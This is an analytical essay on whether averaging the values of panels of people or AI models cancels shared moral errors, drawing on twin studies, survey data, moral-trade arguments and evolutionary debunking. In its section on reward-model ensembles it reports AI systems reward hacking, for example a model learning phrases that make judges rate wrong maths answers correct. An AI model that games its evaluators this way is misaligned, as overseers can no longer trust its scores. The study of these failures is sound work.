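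*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites earlier research in which authoritarianism scores correlated at 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins, after correcting for measurement error. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives a heritability of 0.56. This is probably too low, because people tend to marry those with similar attitudes, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than this method assumes. The scores of the twins' parents correlated at 0.45.

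Kandler and colleagues' own study included parents and other siblings to allow for this, and covered 1,440 German families. It looked at authoritarianism, which involves a preference for security and established conventions, and social dominance orientation, a preference for ranking groups and favouring one's own. Genes and environment contributed to both attitudes. Parents also passed on authoritarianism by means other than genes, but there was little sign of this for social dominance. The researchers had expected genes to matter more as people got older, but found no significant change between groups aged about 15, 21 and 27.

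Other twin studies broadly agree. Combined data on more than 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies showed that genes contributed to political ideology on almost every measure, though not on a question that used the words "Left–Right". *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites a heritability of 0.56 for conservatism among twins raised apart. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* applies the method to how strongly people react to injustice and attributes the trait to two heritable motives, one principled and one opportunistic.

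These findings support the human panel's independence. The genetic influence on political attitudes seems to come from thousands of variants with tiny effects, so five unrelated people will have inherited different combinations. Some of their disagreements would probably remain even if they had gone to the same school and read the same newspapers. A panel of married couples or siblings would be less varied.

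But twin studies can't detect an error that everyone inherits. People have two legs because of their genes, yet the heritability of leg number is close to zero because accidents cause most of the exceptions. Similarly, if genes made everyone care too little about strangers, this would add nothing to the heritability of any attitude. However heritable social dominance is, almost everyone might favour their own group too much.

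### Moral blind spots in history

The history of slavery is more direct evidence of shared error. Societies in the ancient Mediterranean, China, West Africa and the Americas all practised slavery, despite having little or no contact with each other, and most of their free people seem to have considered it normal. This would be a remarkable coincidence if each society's errors had been independent. The error more likely had common causes, such as a tendency to give less weight to outsiders' interests, or wars that supplied captives whose labour was profitable.

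*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) argues from such cases that our society is probably guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it. Most other societies have been, and we have little reason to think ours is an exception. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice but did not recognize the wrongs they still committed, such as slavery and crucifixion.

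Williams adds that our practices could be terribly wrong in many different ways, so they may well be wrong in at least one, even if each is unlikely. Suppose there are ten possible catastrophes and each has a 5 percent chance of being real. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as low as 5 percent. The chance that we have a blind spot therefore depends partly on how correlated our possible mistakes are.

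Linch (2019) notes in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)* that the argument assumes morality is objective, or nearly so. If right and wrong were whatever a society approves of, it would be hard for a whole society to be wrong without knowing it. The argument also includes no comparison with AI systems, which may have picked up the same blind spots from human writing.

Slavery is better evidence that people with power share errors than that all people do. Some free people condemned it, including Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in the fourth-century Roman Empire, and enslaved people presumably didn't think their own enslavement was right. A panel of five slaveholders would have shared the error, but a panel drawn at random from the whole population might have included some of its victims. The victims of factory farming, by contrast, are animals, so even a randomly drawn panel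 of humans would not include any.

Societies also had different blind spots. Rome gave up human sacrifice while other societies continued it, and for more than two thousand years Jains have refused to kill animals for food. A critic of one society's practices could therefore point to another that managed without them. This makes it less likely that all humans share any particular error.

Dissenters have little influence on a compromise that averages everyone's wishes, though. If four members of a panel want to spend nothing on animal welfare and the fifth, a Jain, wants to spend 50 percent, the average is 10 percent. Dissenters matter more when they have time to persuade others, which took centuries with slavery. Even the agreement that followed was not entirely independent, because many countries abolished slavery or the slave trade under pressure from Britain, as Forethought points out.

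### Whether human values are converging

If the world's moral traditions are merging, future critics will have fewer of them to draw on. The case for convergence, as Forethought describes it, is that people tend to become more secular and put more emphasis on self-expression as societies grow richer, and that most undemocratic governments now at least pretend to be democratic. But Forethought doubts that this is convergence on the truth. If China had industrialized first, for example, modern values might be less individualistic. If values aren't converging on the truth, convergence might just replace many different errors with a single shared one.

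The World Values Survey, however, found that countries' average answers moved further apart between 1981 and 2022 on 27 of the 40 value questions it asked throughout. The data cover 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part more than once. The spread between countries grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 percent on euthanasia.

| Question | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
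|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in children (% who chose it) | 39 | 18 | 32 | 49 |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The two countries moved in opposite directions on obedience. Both became more accepting of divorce, but Australia changed much faster, which shows how people around the world can follow the same trend and still grow further apart.

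Most of the divergence came from rich Western countries moving away from the rest, and it slowed after the 2000s, while neighbouring countries became more alike. A worldwide panel should therefore be more varied than it would have been in 1981, but a panel from several countries in one region may be less varied. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, although in the United States the main groups of like-minded citizens moved further apart between 1988 and 2024.

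This is only modest evidence that human errors are becoming more independent. The seven questions on which countries diverged most concerned homosexuality, euthanasia, children's obedience, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. Except perhaps for abortion, these are about how living people may treat themselves and each other. Countries could disagree more and more about such questions and continue to share a mistaken view of how to treat animals, such as chickens.

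### Whether AI use makes people more alike

People may also come to share errors because they ask the same AI systems for advice. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) reviews the concern that language models consistently promote some values over others and so make their users' values more uniform. People seem to trust these systems on moral questions, perhaps more than they trust ethicists.

AI systems can change people's moral views in experiments. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes an experiment with about 270 participants, in which some talked to a model that favoured following moral rules and others to a model that favoured whatever had the best overall outcome. Compared with a control group, the first model made people more inclined to follow rules (by 0.77 standard deviations) and less inclined to judge by outcomes (by 0.75). The second model made people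 more inclined to judge by outcomes (by 0.67) but didn't significantly change their attachment to rules.

These are large effects, but the experimenters had deliberately given each model a strong moral outlook, and the two models pushed people in different directions. If everyone used the same model, such influence would increase or reduce their shared error, depending on the direction of the push. It could also make people disagree more if they used models with different outlooks.

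A personalized assistant might instead reinforce what its user already believes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, the values that work best in a society change over time, and people gradually adjust to them. Each person's assistant estimates that person's values and pulls them back towards its estimate, which is always somewhat out of date.

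Suppose the best-adapted values move by *v* at each step, and a person closes a fraction *w* of the gap between their own values and these. The assistant corrects a fraction *λ* of the error in its picture of the person's values, and pulls the person towards that picture with strength *α*. Without random changes and differences between neighbours, the best-adapted values, the person's values and the assistant's picture all end up moving at speed *v*. The assistant's picture is then *v*/*λ* behind the person, and the person is (*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*) behind the best-adapted values. If *α* is 0.2 and *λ* is 0.05, the person is five times as far behind as they would be without an assistant.

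With assistants like this, people could keep many of their differences and still all lag behind the best-adapted values in the same direction. Measured against those values, the lag is a shared error. But the best-adapted values are the ones that help people get on in their society, which may not be the right ones, and Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claims. Their results come from equations and simulations, not from observing people. They also find that an assistant that updates its picture faster reduces the problem.

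*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) offers more direct evidence about ordinary AI use. Participants discussed dilemmas with one of three commercial models and wrote advice about them. With all three models, their priorities shifted towards values with a more personal focus. However, different participants' advice did not become detectably more similar. Each participant's advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

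The shift was temporary, so it is hard to know what years of daily use would do. But the combination of results matters for the panels, because people can come to share more error without their views becoming more alike. Suppose five people want to give future generations 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 percent of a resource, and the right share is 50. If talking to an AI system makes each of them want to give 5 points less, they will disagree as much as before, but their average will be 5 points too low.

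## Which errors a compromise can cancel

Averaging a panel's wishes shrinks the errors particular to each member but leaves shared errors unchanged. Most errors are a mixture of the two. A little algebra shows how much each extra member helps, and why a panel with correlated errors can still do better than one with uncorrelated errors.

### A model of shared and individual error

Suppose an agent's error on each issue is the shared error plus an individual error that is unrelated to anyone else's. Squaring the errors prevents those that are too high from canceling those that are too low when they are averaged. Let *S* be the average square of the shared part over many issues, and *I* the average square of the individual part. These are the variances of the two parts if each part averages zero. One agent acting alone has an expected squared error of *S* + *I*.

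When *n* agents average their wishes, the error they share stays the same, but their individual errors partly cancel. The sum of *n* unrelated errors has an expected square of *nI*. Dividing the sum by *n* divides its square by *n*², which leaves *I*/*n*. The average therefore has an expected squared error of *S* + *I*/*n*.

The error correlation in this model is *r* = *S*/(*S* + *I*), and the effective number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. If *r* is 0.2, five people count as about 2.8 independent people, and a billion count as about five. If *r* is 0.8, five models count as about 1.2 independent models, and no number of models can count as more than 1.25. The formula for the effective number comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine AI models judging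 text and found that they counted as about 2.2 independent models.

Choices between two options have a similar limit. A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives the accuracy of a group that pools its members' scores for the two options. If each member alone would pick the better option 84 percent of the time, a very large group would pick it almost 99 percent of the time when the correlation between members' errors is 0.2, but only about 87 percent of the time when it is 0.8.

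Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that disagreement among a panel's members depends only on their individual errors, so it can't be used to measure the error they share. Studying the members' wishes more closely can't reveal the shared error either. Measuring it requires a reference standard from outside the panel, and any mistake in that standard distorts the result. If the standard is 5 points too high, the members will seem to share an error of 5 points in the other direction.

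### How more correlated agents can do better

A high error correlation can mean that the shared error is large or that the individual errors are small. If a developer removed its models' individual errors and left their shared error unchanged, every model would improve and their error correlation would rise. The table compares people with two hypothetical populations of models.

| Population | *S* | *I* | *r* | Squared error of one | Average of 5 | Average of 100 |
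|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 16 | 0.2 | 20 | 7.2 | 4.16 |
| Models with a small shared error | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.005 |
| Models with a large shared error | 8 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 8.005 |

Pooling five models with a small shared error leaves an error of 2.1, compared with 4.16 for a hundred people, even though the models' errors are far more correlated. The people gain much more from pooling, but it can't reduce their error below the 4 they all share.

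If the models' *S* is 8 instead of 2, a single model still has a much lower error than a single person, at 8.5 against 20. But averaging four people's answers reduces the error to 8.0, which no number of these models can beat, so comparing individuals is a poor guide to comparing panels.

A panel could also combine people and models, with half the weight going to a hundred people and half to five models that have a small shared error. If the two groups' shared errors are unrelated, the panel's expected squared error is about 1.6, which is lower than for either group alone. But models learn from human writing, so they may well have inherited some of our shared errors. If the two shared errors have a correlation of 0.5, the panel's expected squared error rises to about 2.3, slightly higher than for the models alone.

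### Whether real compromises resemble averaging

Averaging works well when the plans between the members' preferred plans are also sensible. A resource can be split 60–40 as easily as 50–50, but some choices have no good midpoint. Suppose two members favour different vaccines, each needing two doses. Giving everyone one dose of each might protect nobody, although either member's plan would have worked.

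Other procedures can also give very different results from averaging, even when the only question is how to split money. In the earlier example of a panel, four members want to spend nothing on animals and a Jain wants to spend half.

| Form of compromise | Share spent on animals |
|---|---|
| Average of the members' wishes | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0% |
| Any member can veto a change | Whatever it was before |
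| Each member spends a fifth of the money | 10% |
| Merged goal, then maximized | 0% to 10% |

A majority vote on a single number tends to settle on the middle member's preferred number, which is useful when one member makes a large individual error. On the panel where four members want to give future people 52 percent and a fifth wants to give 90, the vote settles on 52. But the majority also outvotes the Jain, whether or not the Jain is right.

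A veto can stop a terrible plan if even one member sees what is wrong with it, but it can also stop good plans. If each of five members independently rejects a good plan by mistake one time in ten, all five will accept it only 59 percent of the time. Vetoes also protect errors already in the status quo. If factory farming exists when the panel first meets, a single member who likes cheap meat can veto a ban on it.

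Dividing the resource gives the same result as averaging when only the totals matter. The Jain spends half of a one-fifth share on animals, which is 10 percent of the whole. But suppose the members divide some land and each builds a town. One forgets parks, another forgets schools, and the others each forget something else. These errors don't cancel, because a resident of the town without parks gains little from parks elsewhere. If the members had combined their plans before building, they could have included all of these things in every town.

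Merging goals means adding up the members' scores for each possible outcome and choosing the outcome with the highest total. In the example, animals get a tenth of the total weight, because four members give them none and the Jain gives them half. Their share of the money depends on how quickly further spending loses value. If each doubling of spending on a cause adds the same amount of value, animals get 10 percent, as with averaging. If spending must quadruple to double the value, they get about 1.2 percent. If twice the money always does twice the good, they get nothing, because each dollar adds more to the total when spent on people.

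### When members leave something out

A merged goal is most useful when the members' individual goals omit different things. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied agents that maximize a goal that omits something valuable. They assumed that all valuable things compete for limited resources, and proved that if such an agent settles on a final state, everything missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible level. As long as a missing good is above that level, the agent can give up a little of it to get more of something its goal includes.

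"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system only for the first two. Its recommendations improve overall at first, then get worse as it gives up variety and well-being for small gains in revenue and engagement.

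Suppose each of five agents has a 0.1 probability of leaving out a given good, such as friendship. The probability that all five leave it out is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, if the omissions are independent, and 0.1 if they are shared. For a list of a hundred goods, a merged goal that keeps any good at least one agent includes would leave out an average of 0.001 goods in the independent case and ten in the shared case. With independent omissions, a majority vote on what to include would leave out friendship more often, about 0.9 percent of the time, because only three agents need to omit it.

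Knowing how often each pair of agents on a five-member panel errs together isn't enough to work out how often all five will. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this for groups of three or more AI models answering questions. For example, suppose each member leaves out friendship 10 percent of the time, and each pair leaves it out together 2 percent of the time. On one such panel, all five members might leave it out together 2 percent of the time and never overlap otherwise. On another, at most two members might ever leave it out at once. Every pair has the same error correlation on both panels, but all five members leave out friendship together only on the first.

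Chen found that 67 AI models all gave wrong answers to the same problems in a maths set, about 5 percent of the total, which is more than twice the share expected from their pairwise correlations.

### When maximization undoes the compromise

Including a good in the merged goal doesn't guarantee that the outcome will contain any of it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that value everything people value but give some things the wrong weight. In one example, an agent running a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it might buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, even if customers hate the food.

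Cross and colleagues proved a general version of this. If nobody could get more of one good in an outcome without giving up some of another, then some set of values that includes every human good makes that outcome the best one possible, however bad people think it is. But they did not show how likely training is to produce such values. Averaging should also make them less likely, at least if some members overrate the number of meals and others overrate satisfaction.

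A merged goal can protect a panel of agents from some extreme mistakes. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that scores almost every outcome accurately but gives a perfect score to the worst possible one. A search for the highest score will find this error. Suppose five agents score outcomes from 0 to 1, and each gives a 1 to a different terrible outcome that deserves 0. If the other four score that outcome correctly, it averages only 0.2, and the panel will prefer a good outcome that all five score at 0.9. But if all five give a 1 to the same terrible outcome, it averages 1 and the panel chooses it.

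The protection depends on limiting the scores. If one member could give a score of 100 to a terrible outcome it favours, that outcome would average 20 and win easily. Members would need equal influence over the total, which is hard to arrange for agents with very different goals.

Limits on scores don't always help either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that mistakenly values a means to its goal, as a person might come to value money for its own sake. The agent can stay where it is and keep collecting a small mistaken reward, or pursue its real goal, which is worth 20 times as much but involves a very long wait afterwards. If the wait is long enough, staying put earns the highest average reward.

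If only one of five members made this mistake, merging their goals would cut the mistaken reward to a fifth of its size. But with a long enough wait, even the smaller reward would keep the panel from pursuing its real goal, so merging goals can make an individual error smaller without limiting its consequences.

### Carlsmith's doubt about many agents

Carlsmith thinks people often assume that having many powerful agents would help someone even if none of the agents shared that person's exact values, but he hasn't found a convincing argument for this. If value is fragile, it isn't obvious why a future optimized by a hundred agents with slightly different values would be worth more to that person than a future optimized by one.

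The agents might divide the universe among themselves. Carlsmith imagines one agent that fills its share with paperclips, another that makes staples and a third that makes thumbtacks. The result is more varied than a universe of paperclips, but no better for someone who values none of the three. The agents might instead merge their goals and act as one agent, but that agent would also have the wrong values.

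The best reply is that the agents in the example share the largest possible error. None of them values anything worthwhile, so they have nothing worthwhile to contribute to a merged goal. Carlsmith himself says that paperclips are much more than slightly different from human values, and that an AI system with a somewhat odd idea of helpfulness might be a better example. If five such systems had different odd ideas, merging their goals would dilute each one. Dividing the universe among them would not, because each system would pursue its own idea to the extreme in its share.

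Another reply is that agents who check each other's power can't optimize so extremely. They might get 90 percent of what they want instead of 99.9999 percent, and perhaps most of the harm comes from pursuing the last few percent. Carlsmith has trouble thinking of a concrete example, and points out that an agent with rivals will still do the best it can with the options it has.

Giving each member of a panel a veto might cancel some errors. A member that most wants to fill the universe with staples may have to accept a less extreme plan to get everyone's consent. But a plan that all the members accept may still be terrible for someone who isn't on the panel. For example, five people who eat meat could easily agree on a plan that is moderate except in how it treats chickens.

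Some people also hope that agents who compete and cooperate will produce something healthier than any of them intended, as an ecosystem or a market can. Carlsmith thinks this deserves more study, but says it is unclear why the result would be better by an outsider's standards. Markets often serve people's interests without anyone planning it, but they mainly serve people with money to spend.

Someone might also hope that at least one of so many agents will share their values. Carlsmith objects that this changes the question, since he was asking about a future in which none of them do. He also thinks that even a large group of agents is unlikely to include one with exactly the right values. But the hope matters in practice, because a minority that cares about something may be able to trade for it with a majority that doesn't.

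### What moral trade adds

Moral trade is an exchange that at least one side makes because it thinks the exchange will improve the world. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world has improved, though neither has changed their mind.

Trade can make errors less harmful without correcting them. Suppose four panel members are indifferent to the suffering of digital minds, and preventing it would take 1 percent of the resource from them. The fifth member cares about it a great deal and controls 20 percent. Averaging the five members' concern might give digital minds little protection, but the fifth member can offer the others 2 percent of the resource to prevent the suffering, which leaves all five better off by their own standards.

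The gains can be much larger if the two sides want different things. Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. Two groups can also share the same resources by creating what Forethought calls a hybrid good. If one group values bliss and the other wisdom, they might create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

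Groups with similar values may find it harder to trade, even though averaging might work well for them. If Annie and Bob worship different gods, they may both want every temple for their own god, and neither gains anything from a temple to the other's. Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, could make a better deal with either of them. Forethought expects small gains from trade when both sides always want more resources and each thinks there is only one best way to use them. Each side would then do about as well by keeping its own share.

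The number of members also matters more when members trade than when their values are averaged. A billion people may have an effective number of only five, but they include Jains, environmentalists and others with rare concerns who can bargain for what they value. A view held by one person in a million has about a 1 percent chance of being represented among ten thousand randomly chosen powerholders and a 63 percent chance among a million. A million copies of one model would add few views that the first copy didn't have.

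Trade can't make up for a value that everyone lacks. If nobody in the group cares about chickens, nobody will offer anything on their behalf, even if treating them better would mean giving up very little.

The outcome of trade also depends on the rules. If a majority can ban whatever it dislikes, it may ban something a minority values highly, even when the majority would have accepted a small payment to allow it. Timing can matter too, for example in Nash bargaining, where the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains compared with having no deal. If people bargained now, many might be nearly satisfied with a comfortable life and leave distant galaxies to others. Forethought suggests that once they are extremely rich, they may want each extra galaxy as much as the last, and so need far more to be satisfied.

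### How threats can undo trade

An agent that knows what others care about can use that knowledge to make threats as well as trades. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values. Either way, he would have preferred a world without Alice.

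This is especially a problem for minorities who care about something others overlook. Their concern is useful to a panel because it can correct an omission, but it also gives the other members something to threaten. Forethought adds that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are willing.

Even rare threats could do great damage if it is easier to create terrible things than wonderful ones. Suppose the agents spend 95 percent of all resources well and 5 percent on carrying out threats. The harm cancels all the good if each unit of resources spent on threats does 19 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. Forethought isn't sure that agents with different values could agree on a stable legal system to prevent such threats.

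Trade within a panel of five is safest if members can bargain over what they would each like to do but can't gain by making things worse. A right to veto isn't enough, because a member could threaten to block every plan until the others make concessions.

### Experiments with several imperfect judges

Reward models, which score an AI system's responses, offer a small-scale test of compromise under optimization. Developers can train a system to maximize its average score from several imperfect reward models, called an ensemble. The system may get high scores by exploiting the models' errors, which is called reward hacking. But if those errors differ, a response that only one model overrates shouldn't get a high average score.

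In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether it matters how the judges were trained. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, giving each model different random starting weights and a different sample of the same collection of text. They then turned each model into a reward model five times, again with random differences, giving 25 judges for each task and size. They could then compare ensembles of five judges with separate pretraining to ensembles of five judges built from the same pretrained model.

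All 25 judges were about equally accurate on ordinary test examples, but they often disagreed when choosing the best of many responses. When two judges pretrained separately each picked the best of 16 summaries of a Reddit post, they picked different summaries more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used the judges to pick the best of many summaries, and had a larger reward model compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones.

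| Judges | Chosen summary preferred to an ordinary one |
|---|---|
| One judge, on average | 85.3% |
| Five judges with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five judges with separate pretraining | 90% |

Five judges with shared pretraining lost about a seventh fewer comparisons than a single judge, and five with separate pretraining lost about a third fewer. The larger reward model had learned from the same human preferences as the judges, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore also used a different language model to compare the summaries, and it too preferred those chosen by the judges with separate pretraining.

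However, none of the ensembles eliminated reward hacking. An assistant trained to get high scores from five judges with separate pretraining began writing about half of its answers as lists. Only about 8 percent of the answers in the human preference data were lists, and people hadn't preferred them. A system trained to summarize Reddit posts doubled the length of its summaries, and one trained for factual accuracy left out numbers, presumably because that gave it fewer chances to be wrong. All the judges rewarded these habits, so averaging their scores didn't help.

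The separately pretrained judges in this experiment were more alike than models from rival companies would be. They had the same design, drew on the same collection of text and learned from the same human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that even small differences in training can make errors more independent, but it can't show how much a larger difference would help.

Later work tested more varied judges. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model to solve school maths problems by rewarding it for answers that judge models rated as correct. The four judges came from different developers, and one was the model being trained. The model's accuracy improved at first, then collapsed with further training while its rewards kept rising. It had learned to write things like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct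 answer", which led most of the judges to rate its answers as correct.

This is fairly strong evidence that models from different developers can share a weakness that training will find, though these were small models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that using different model families didn't eliminate shared errors among ten AI judges.

Other researchers have tried to build ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that attach several scoring layers to one network, give one network several LoRA add-ons, or average the weights of several reward models. Judges built on one network need less compute because they share most of their weights, but this sharing also gives them more errors in common. The LoRA add-ons seem to work better against reward hacking than the scoring layers do.

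Afrin and Shihab tested every possible combination of five judges on maths problems and found that combining judges helped modestly. A weak model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the judges picked one. All five judges together picked a correct answer about 10 percent of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. More complicated ways of combining the scores, such as using only the lowest, were not clearly better than a plain average. In a separate test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

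The same paper also calculates how searching through more options makes errors worse. If very large errors are rare enough, a panel that chooses the plan with the highest average score out of *K* plans will overrate it by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) on average, where *v* is the variance across plans of the panel's average error. Going from a hundred plans to a million raises this limit by about 73 percent. Tripling the panel can bring the limit back down if the members' errors are entirely individual, but adding members makes almost no difference if the errors are mostly shared.

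Information from outside the panel helped most in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. When they told the judges the true answers to 10 percent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and even 1 percent prevented most of the damage. This worked because maths problems have known answers. To do the same for a panel's values, someone would have to know the right answer to at least a few moral questions, such as how much to give future generations.

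## What a value error is measured against

How much a panel should spend on animals depends on the reference standard. Changing the standard shifts every member's error by the same amount, so it changes the error they share but not the part specific to each member. It doesn't change the members' values or how far apart they are.

Suppose people would on average spend 4 percent of a resource on farmed animals, and individuals typically differ from that average by 6 percentage points. If the right share is 6 percent, people's shared error is 2 points, and the correlation between their errors is 4/(4 + 36), or 0.1. If the right share is 30 percent, their shared error is 26 points and the correlation is 676/(676 + 36), or about 0.95. A large crowd therefore counts as about ten independent people if the right share is 6 percent, but as barely more than one if it is 30 percent.

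### Three standards

Idealized human values are what people would value after learning more and thinking longer in ways they endorse. If nearly everyone would still care more about their own children than about strangers, that preference is part of the standard, and a perfectly impartial AI system would be in error. Any other value that models share and people would reject on reflection is also an error. This standard therefore tends to favour people, though they may share some mistakes they would give up on reflection, such as neglecting chickens they have never thought about.

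A mind-independent moral truth would hold regardless of what people valued, even after reflection. It could be far from the values people have in common, so a preference that all humans share could be a very large error.

If one person's values are the standard, any difference in someone else's values is an error. If Bob wants what is best for Bob and Sally wants what is best for Sally, each is wrong by the other's standard. Carlsmith asks whether, if value is fragile, most people are "paperclippers" relative to one another. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that people should distrust even their own later selves, because reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would create a future far better than paperclips.

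Strangers' value errors are correlated when they are measured against the values of one randomly chosen person. Let *V* be the average squared distance between one person's values and the human average. A stranger's expected squared error is 2*V*, because the stranger and the chosen person each contribute *V*. Averaging the values of many strangers removes the strangers' contribution but not the chosen person's, which is common to all their errors. The correlation between strangers' errors is therefore 0.5, and averaging any number of strangers reduces the expected squared error no more than averaging two people with independent errors would.

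Five strangers have an expected squared error of 1.2*V*. Five models that agree completely, at a squared distance *T* from the human average, have an expected squared error of *V* + *T*. One such model does better than one stranger if *T* is less than *V*, which is close to Grace's point about AI systems inside the human region. But the five models do better than five strangers only if *T* is less than a fifth of *V*.

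### Street's argument from evolution

How far people's values are from a mind-independent moral truth depends partly on where those values came from. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues that natural selection has heavily shaped them. An animal that treated an act's danger as a reason to do it would run off cliffs, and one that treated kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own offspring, so neither would leave many descendants. Selection favoured tendencies to protect oneself and one's children, return favours and punish harm, and people nearly everywhere make moral judgments that fit these tendencies.

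Street thinks natural selection influenced our value judgments indirectly. It shaped basic tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and the capacity for reflective judgment came later. But if the tendencies had been different, the judgments would have been too. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not resent them for it.

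Street argues against moral realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of anyone's attitudes. Realists have to explain how natural selection is related to these truths. If there is no relation, human values could match the truths only by luck, just as a boat pushed around by wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. Street doubts that reflection would correct the errors, because people can test a value judgment only against their other value judgments, which selection also shaped.

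If there is a relation, the realist's natural explanation is that ancestors who could perceive moral truths had more surviving children. Street thinks a better explanation is that parents who felt they should care for their children did so, and left more descendants whether or not the feeling was correct. This also explains evolved tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse. It even explains why people consider killing a human much more serious than killing an animal, without assuming that they are right.

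Street concludes that realism is false, not that human values are mostly mistaken. In her view, truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who hold values. People can still be wrong. For example, someone who thinks outsiders deserve less is mistaken if that judgment wouldn't survive scrutiny in light of his other values. Street therefore rejects mind-independent truth as a standard but keeps one close to each person's own values on reflection.

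She thinks realism faces the same problem whenever a good scientific explanation of our values, evolutionary or not, makes no reference to moral truth. The training of AI systems may be another such case, because raters reward the answers they like, whether or not those answers are right. A realist who hopes that AI systems will identify moral truths that people have missed needs to explain how training would enable them to do so.

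### How realists reply

One reply is to question the science. Street calls her evolutionary account speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises doubts about the hypotheses that she and the philosopher Richard Joyce rely on.

Other realists accept the evolutionary account but argue that selection could have pushed people towards the truth without anyone perceiving it. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, calls this a "pre-established harmony". He assumes that survival is generally good, so selection, by favouring creatures that sought to survive, also gave them values that are at least roughly right.

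In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune starts from pleasure and pain instead. Selection made nutritious food pleasant and broken bones painful, and people came to value what they enjoy. If pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it and pain is usually bad, selection led people to value things that are good for them. If not, many of our values are probably wrong, but Skarsaune thinks realists should accept that.

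These replies seem to assume part of what is in dispute, since selection would have made people think that survival is good and pain is bad whether or not this is true. But Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, points out that Street's side needs moral assumptions too. To show that selection pushed people away from the moral truth, a critic needs some idea of what that truth is. If morality could be about anything at all, selection might equally have pushed people towards the truth, and the evolutionary account gives us no reason to think we are mistaken.

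Skarsaune's argument treats a chicken's pain as bad for the chicken. Even if he is right, that leaves open how much the pain should matter to anyone else. He accepts that selection may have given people mistaken views on matters less closely tied to pleasure and pain, though he thinks its influence there is weaker. For example, most people he knows reject the tendency to give outsiders lower moral status.

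Some realists deny that evolution has saturated human values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that people can understand quantum field theory, although understanding it never helped our ancestors to reproduce. Perhaps people can also work out moral truths by reasoning. Darwin suggested that if humans lived like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. But if the bees were rational, some might ask whether they had good reason to. Street's claim that evolution has also contaminated reflection depends on the saturation these realists deny.

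The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use the evolutionary argument selectively. They think natural selection explains why people favour themselves and their families, while reason supports equal concern for everyone. If they are right, the neglect of animals is probably a shared human error that reflection can expose. But a critic could explain away equal concern in much the same way. Early humans lived mostly in small groups, where indiscriminate sympathy rarely benefited outsiders, and concern for chickens may be a by-product of that sympathy.

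### Human agreement as evidence

If Street is right about evolution's influence on human values, the moral agreement that surveys find across cultures is weak evidence of moral truth, because much of it comes from inherited tendencies that people share. Agreement from creatures with a different evolutionary history, such as the rational bees Darwin imagined, would be stronger evidence. AI systems can't provide much evidence of this kind, because they learned from human writing.

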